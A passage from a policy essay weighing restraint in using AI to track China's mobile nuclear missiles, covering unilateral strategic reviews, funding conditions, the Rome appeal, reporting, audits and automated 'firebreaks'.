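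Finally, leaders would have to consider what they could get in return for restraint. Acton lists three wartime operations that the United States could limit: flying surveillance aircraft over the areas where Chinese mobile missiles patrol, hunting missile submarines in their protected waters, and attacking command systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Each limit would make a conventional war harder to fight, and he thinks only people with access to classified information can judge whether that disadvantage is worth accepting.

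Colin Kahl, who held Colby's job under President Biden, suggests that the two countries pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. He was replying to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an exchange between American and Chinese experts. Neither country could fully verify that the other was keeping the pledge, but both have some reason to keep it because an intrusion into those systems would also be very dangerous for the intruder.

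Beijing should answer the same questions about its planned network of undersea sensors, which Americans will judge by whether it could find their submarines.

### Objections and replies

Many Americans would object that China will not wait while Washington deliberates, but the United States does not need counterforce to answer Chinese counterforce. If China became better at finding American submarines, the remedy would be quieter submarines and better decoys, because finding Chinese missile trucks faster would not make the submarines harder to find. A review would also give China no agreement to cheat on. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that Beijing favours international arms control on AI partly because it intends to cheat, knowing that American law would make Washington comply. This is a reasonable worry about a treaty, but it does not apply to a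 review.

At the pace of AI progress that METR measured, a slow review would be out of date by the time it was finished, so leaders could set a deadline of a few months and repeat the review when capabilities changed. Research could continue in the meantime. The government would postpone only the steps that adapt a general tool for nuclear use, such as training it on data about Chinese launchers or connecting it to nuclear war plans.

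Restraint without a treaty has some precedent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) counts neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons among cases where Washington and Moscow apparently held back by tacit agreement. The neutron bomb is not an encouraging example, though, because the United States began producing it in 1981.

Others would argue that ambiguity deters. If Chinese leaders suspect that the United States can find their launchers, they may be more careful over Taiwan, and publicly forgoing the capability would remove that reason for caution. But Washington need not publish the review's result, and leaders could still choose to keep China guessing after weighing the danger that China would respond by preparing to fire sooner.

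Keeping the answer secret would also lose some of the benefit of restraint. Acton notes that a country that stops targeting its rivals' weapons escapes the pressure to build more of its own, even if the rivals don't believe it has stopped. But the country has to convince them it has stopped to make them less likely to escalate in a crisis. A secret decision to hold back could save the United States money without making Chinese commanders any less frightened.

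What happened to the impact statements supports the complaint that reviews become paperwork. The best protection is to make funding depend on the outcome. Congress could refuse to pay for integrating tracking software with nuclear planning until the president had signed a written decision, and could assign the analysis to people outside the programme. A president determined to have the capability would sign anyway, but officials would at least have to examine the four programmes in the earlier example together, and the president would have to take responsibility for the result.

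Kahl states the technical objection most clearly, although his "double-distinguishability problem" concerns agreements between countries. Software with military uses is likely to be in both civilian and military networks, and outsiders have great difficulty telling which drones or satellites contain AI. If nobody can separate nuclear uses of AI from the rest, a review might have nothing definite to approve or reject.

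A government reviewing its own programmes has much more information. It can read the code, the training data, the contracts and the war plans. It can find out whether anyone has trained the software to recognise China's truck-mounted DF-31 missile, and whether the results reach the officers who plan nuclear strikes. But it cannot eliminate the underlying ability, because engineers might be able to retrain a tank-finding program to find these missiles within days, and China would know this. A decision to hold back would therefore leave the United States with an untested capability that a sensible president would hesitate to rely on, which is a smaller change than supporters of restraint might hope for.

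### The Rome appeal, reporting and audits

In July 2026, a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome. According to *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), they urged governments to act now, with help from AI developers and researchers, to avoid recklessly integrating AI into nuclear operations. Kimball writes that the nuclear powers could advance this aim by formally committing to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, moving away from plans for prompt retaliation, and agreeing that these weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack.

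He also wants military officials in every nuclear-armed state to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and on how they reduce the risks, with independent audits to check that they follow best practice. This is how his proposals compare with the others:

| Measure | What it would cover | Could it stop a new capability? | Does it need the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic review | Any tool that could threaten a rival's second strike | Yes, if funding depends on it | No |
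| Fail-safe review | Weaknesses in a country's own nuclear systems | Not directly | No |
| Reports and audits | AI used in nuclear operations | Only if they lead to political pressure | No, though Kimball wants all nuclear powers to take part |
| US-China incident channel | Accidents and other incidents involving AI | No | Yes |

The channel in the last row is the one Trump and Xi agreed to in September. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that it would not restrain either country's AI and would have no means of enforcement or verification. She thinks it is better to judge it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese experts in the exchange with Sisson, would go further and have countries announce military AI deployments in advance and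 report on operations afterwards.

Kimball's reports would have an advantage over a strategic review because officials would have to keep producing them, while a review held in 2027 might miss a capability that appeared in 2029. But the reports would cover only nuclear operations, so they might omit software that a conventional command used to find missile trucks.

He also suggests talks on automated "firebreaks", technical barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could stop targeting software from putting nuclear launchers on a conventional target list. That would be difficult with the DF-26, because the software would have to identify which launchers carried nuclear warheads or else exclude all of them. A list of launchers to avoid would also reveal their locations to an attacker.

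Auditors would have a simpler job if officials had to disclose which conventional targeting systems can recognise a rival's nuclear launchers. The auditors would need high security clearances and could not publish most of what they learned. But they could tell the president and a few members of Congress about such a system shortly before it entered service, in time for a review.
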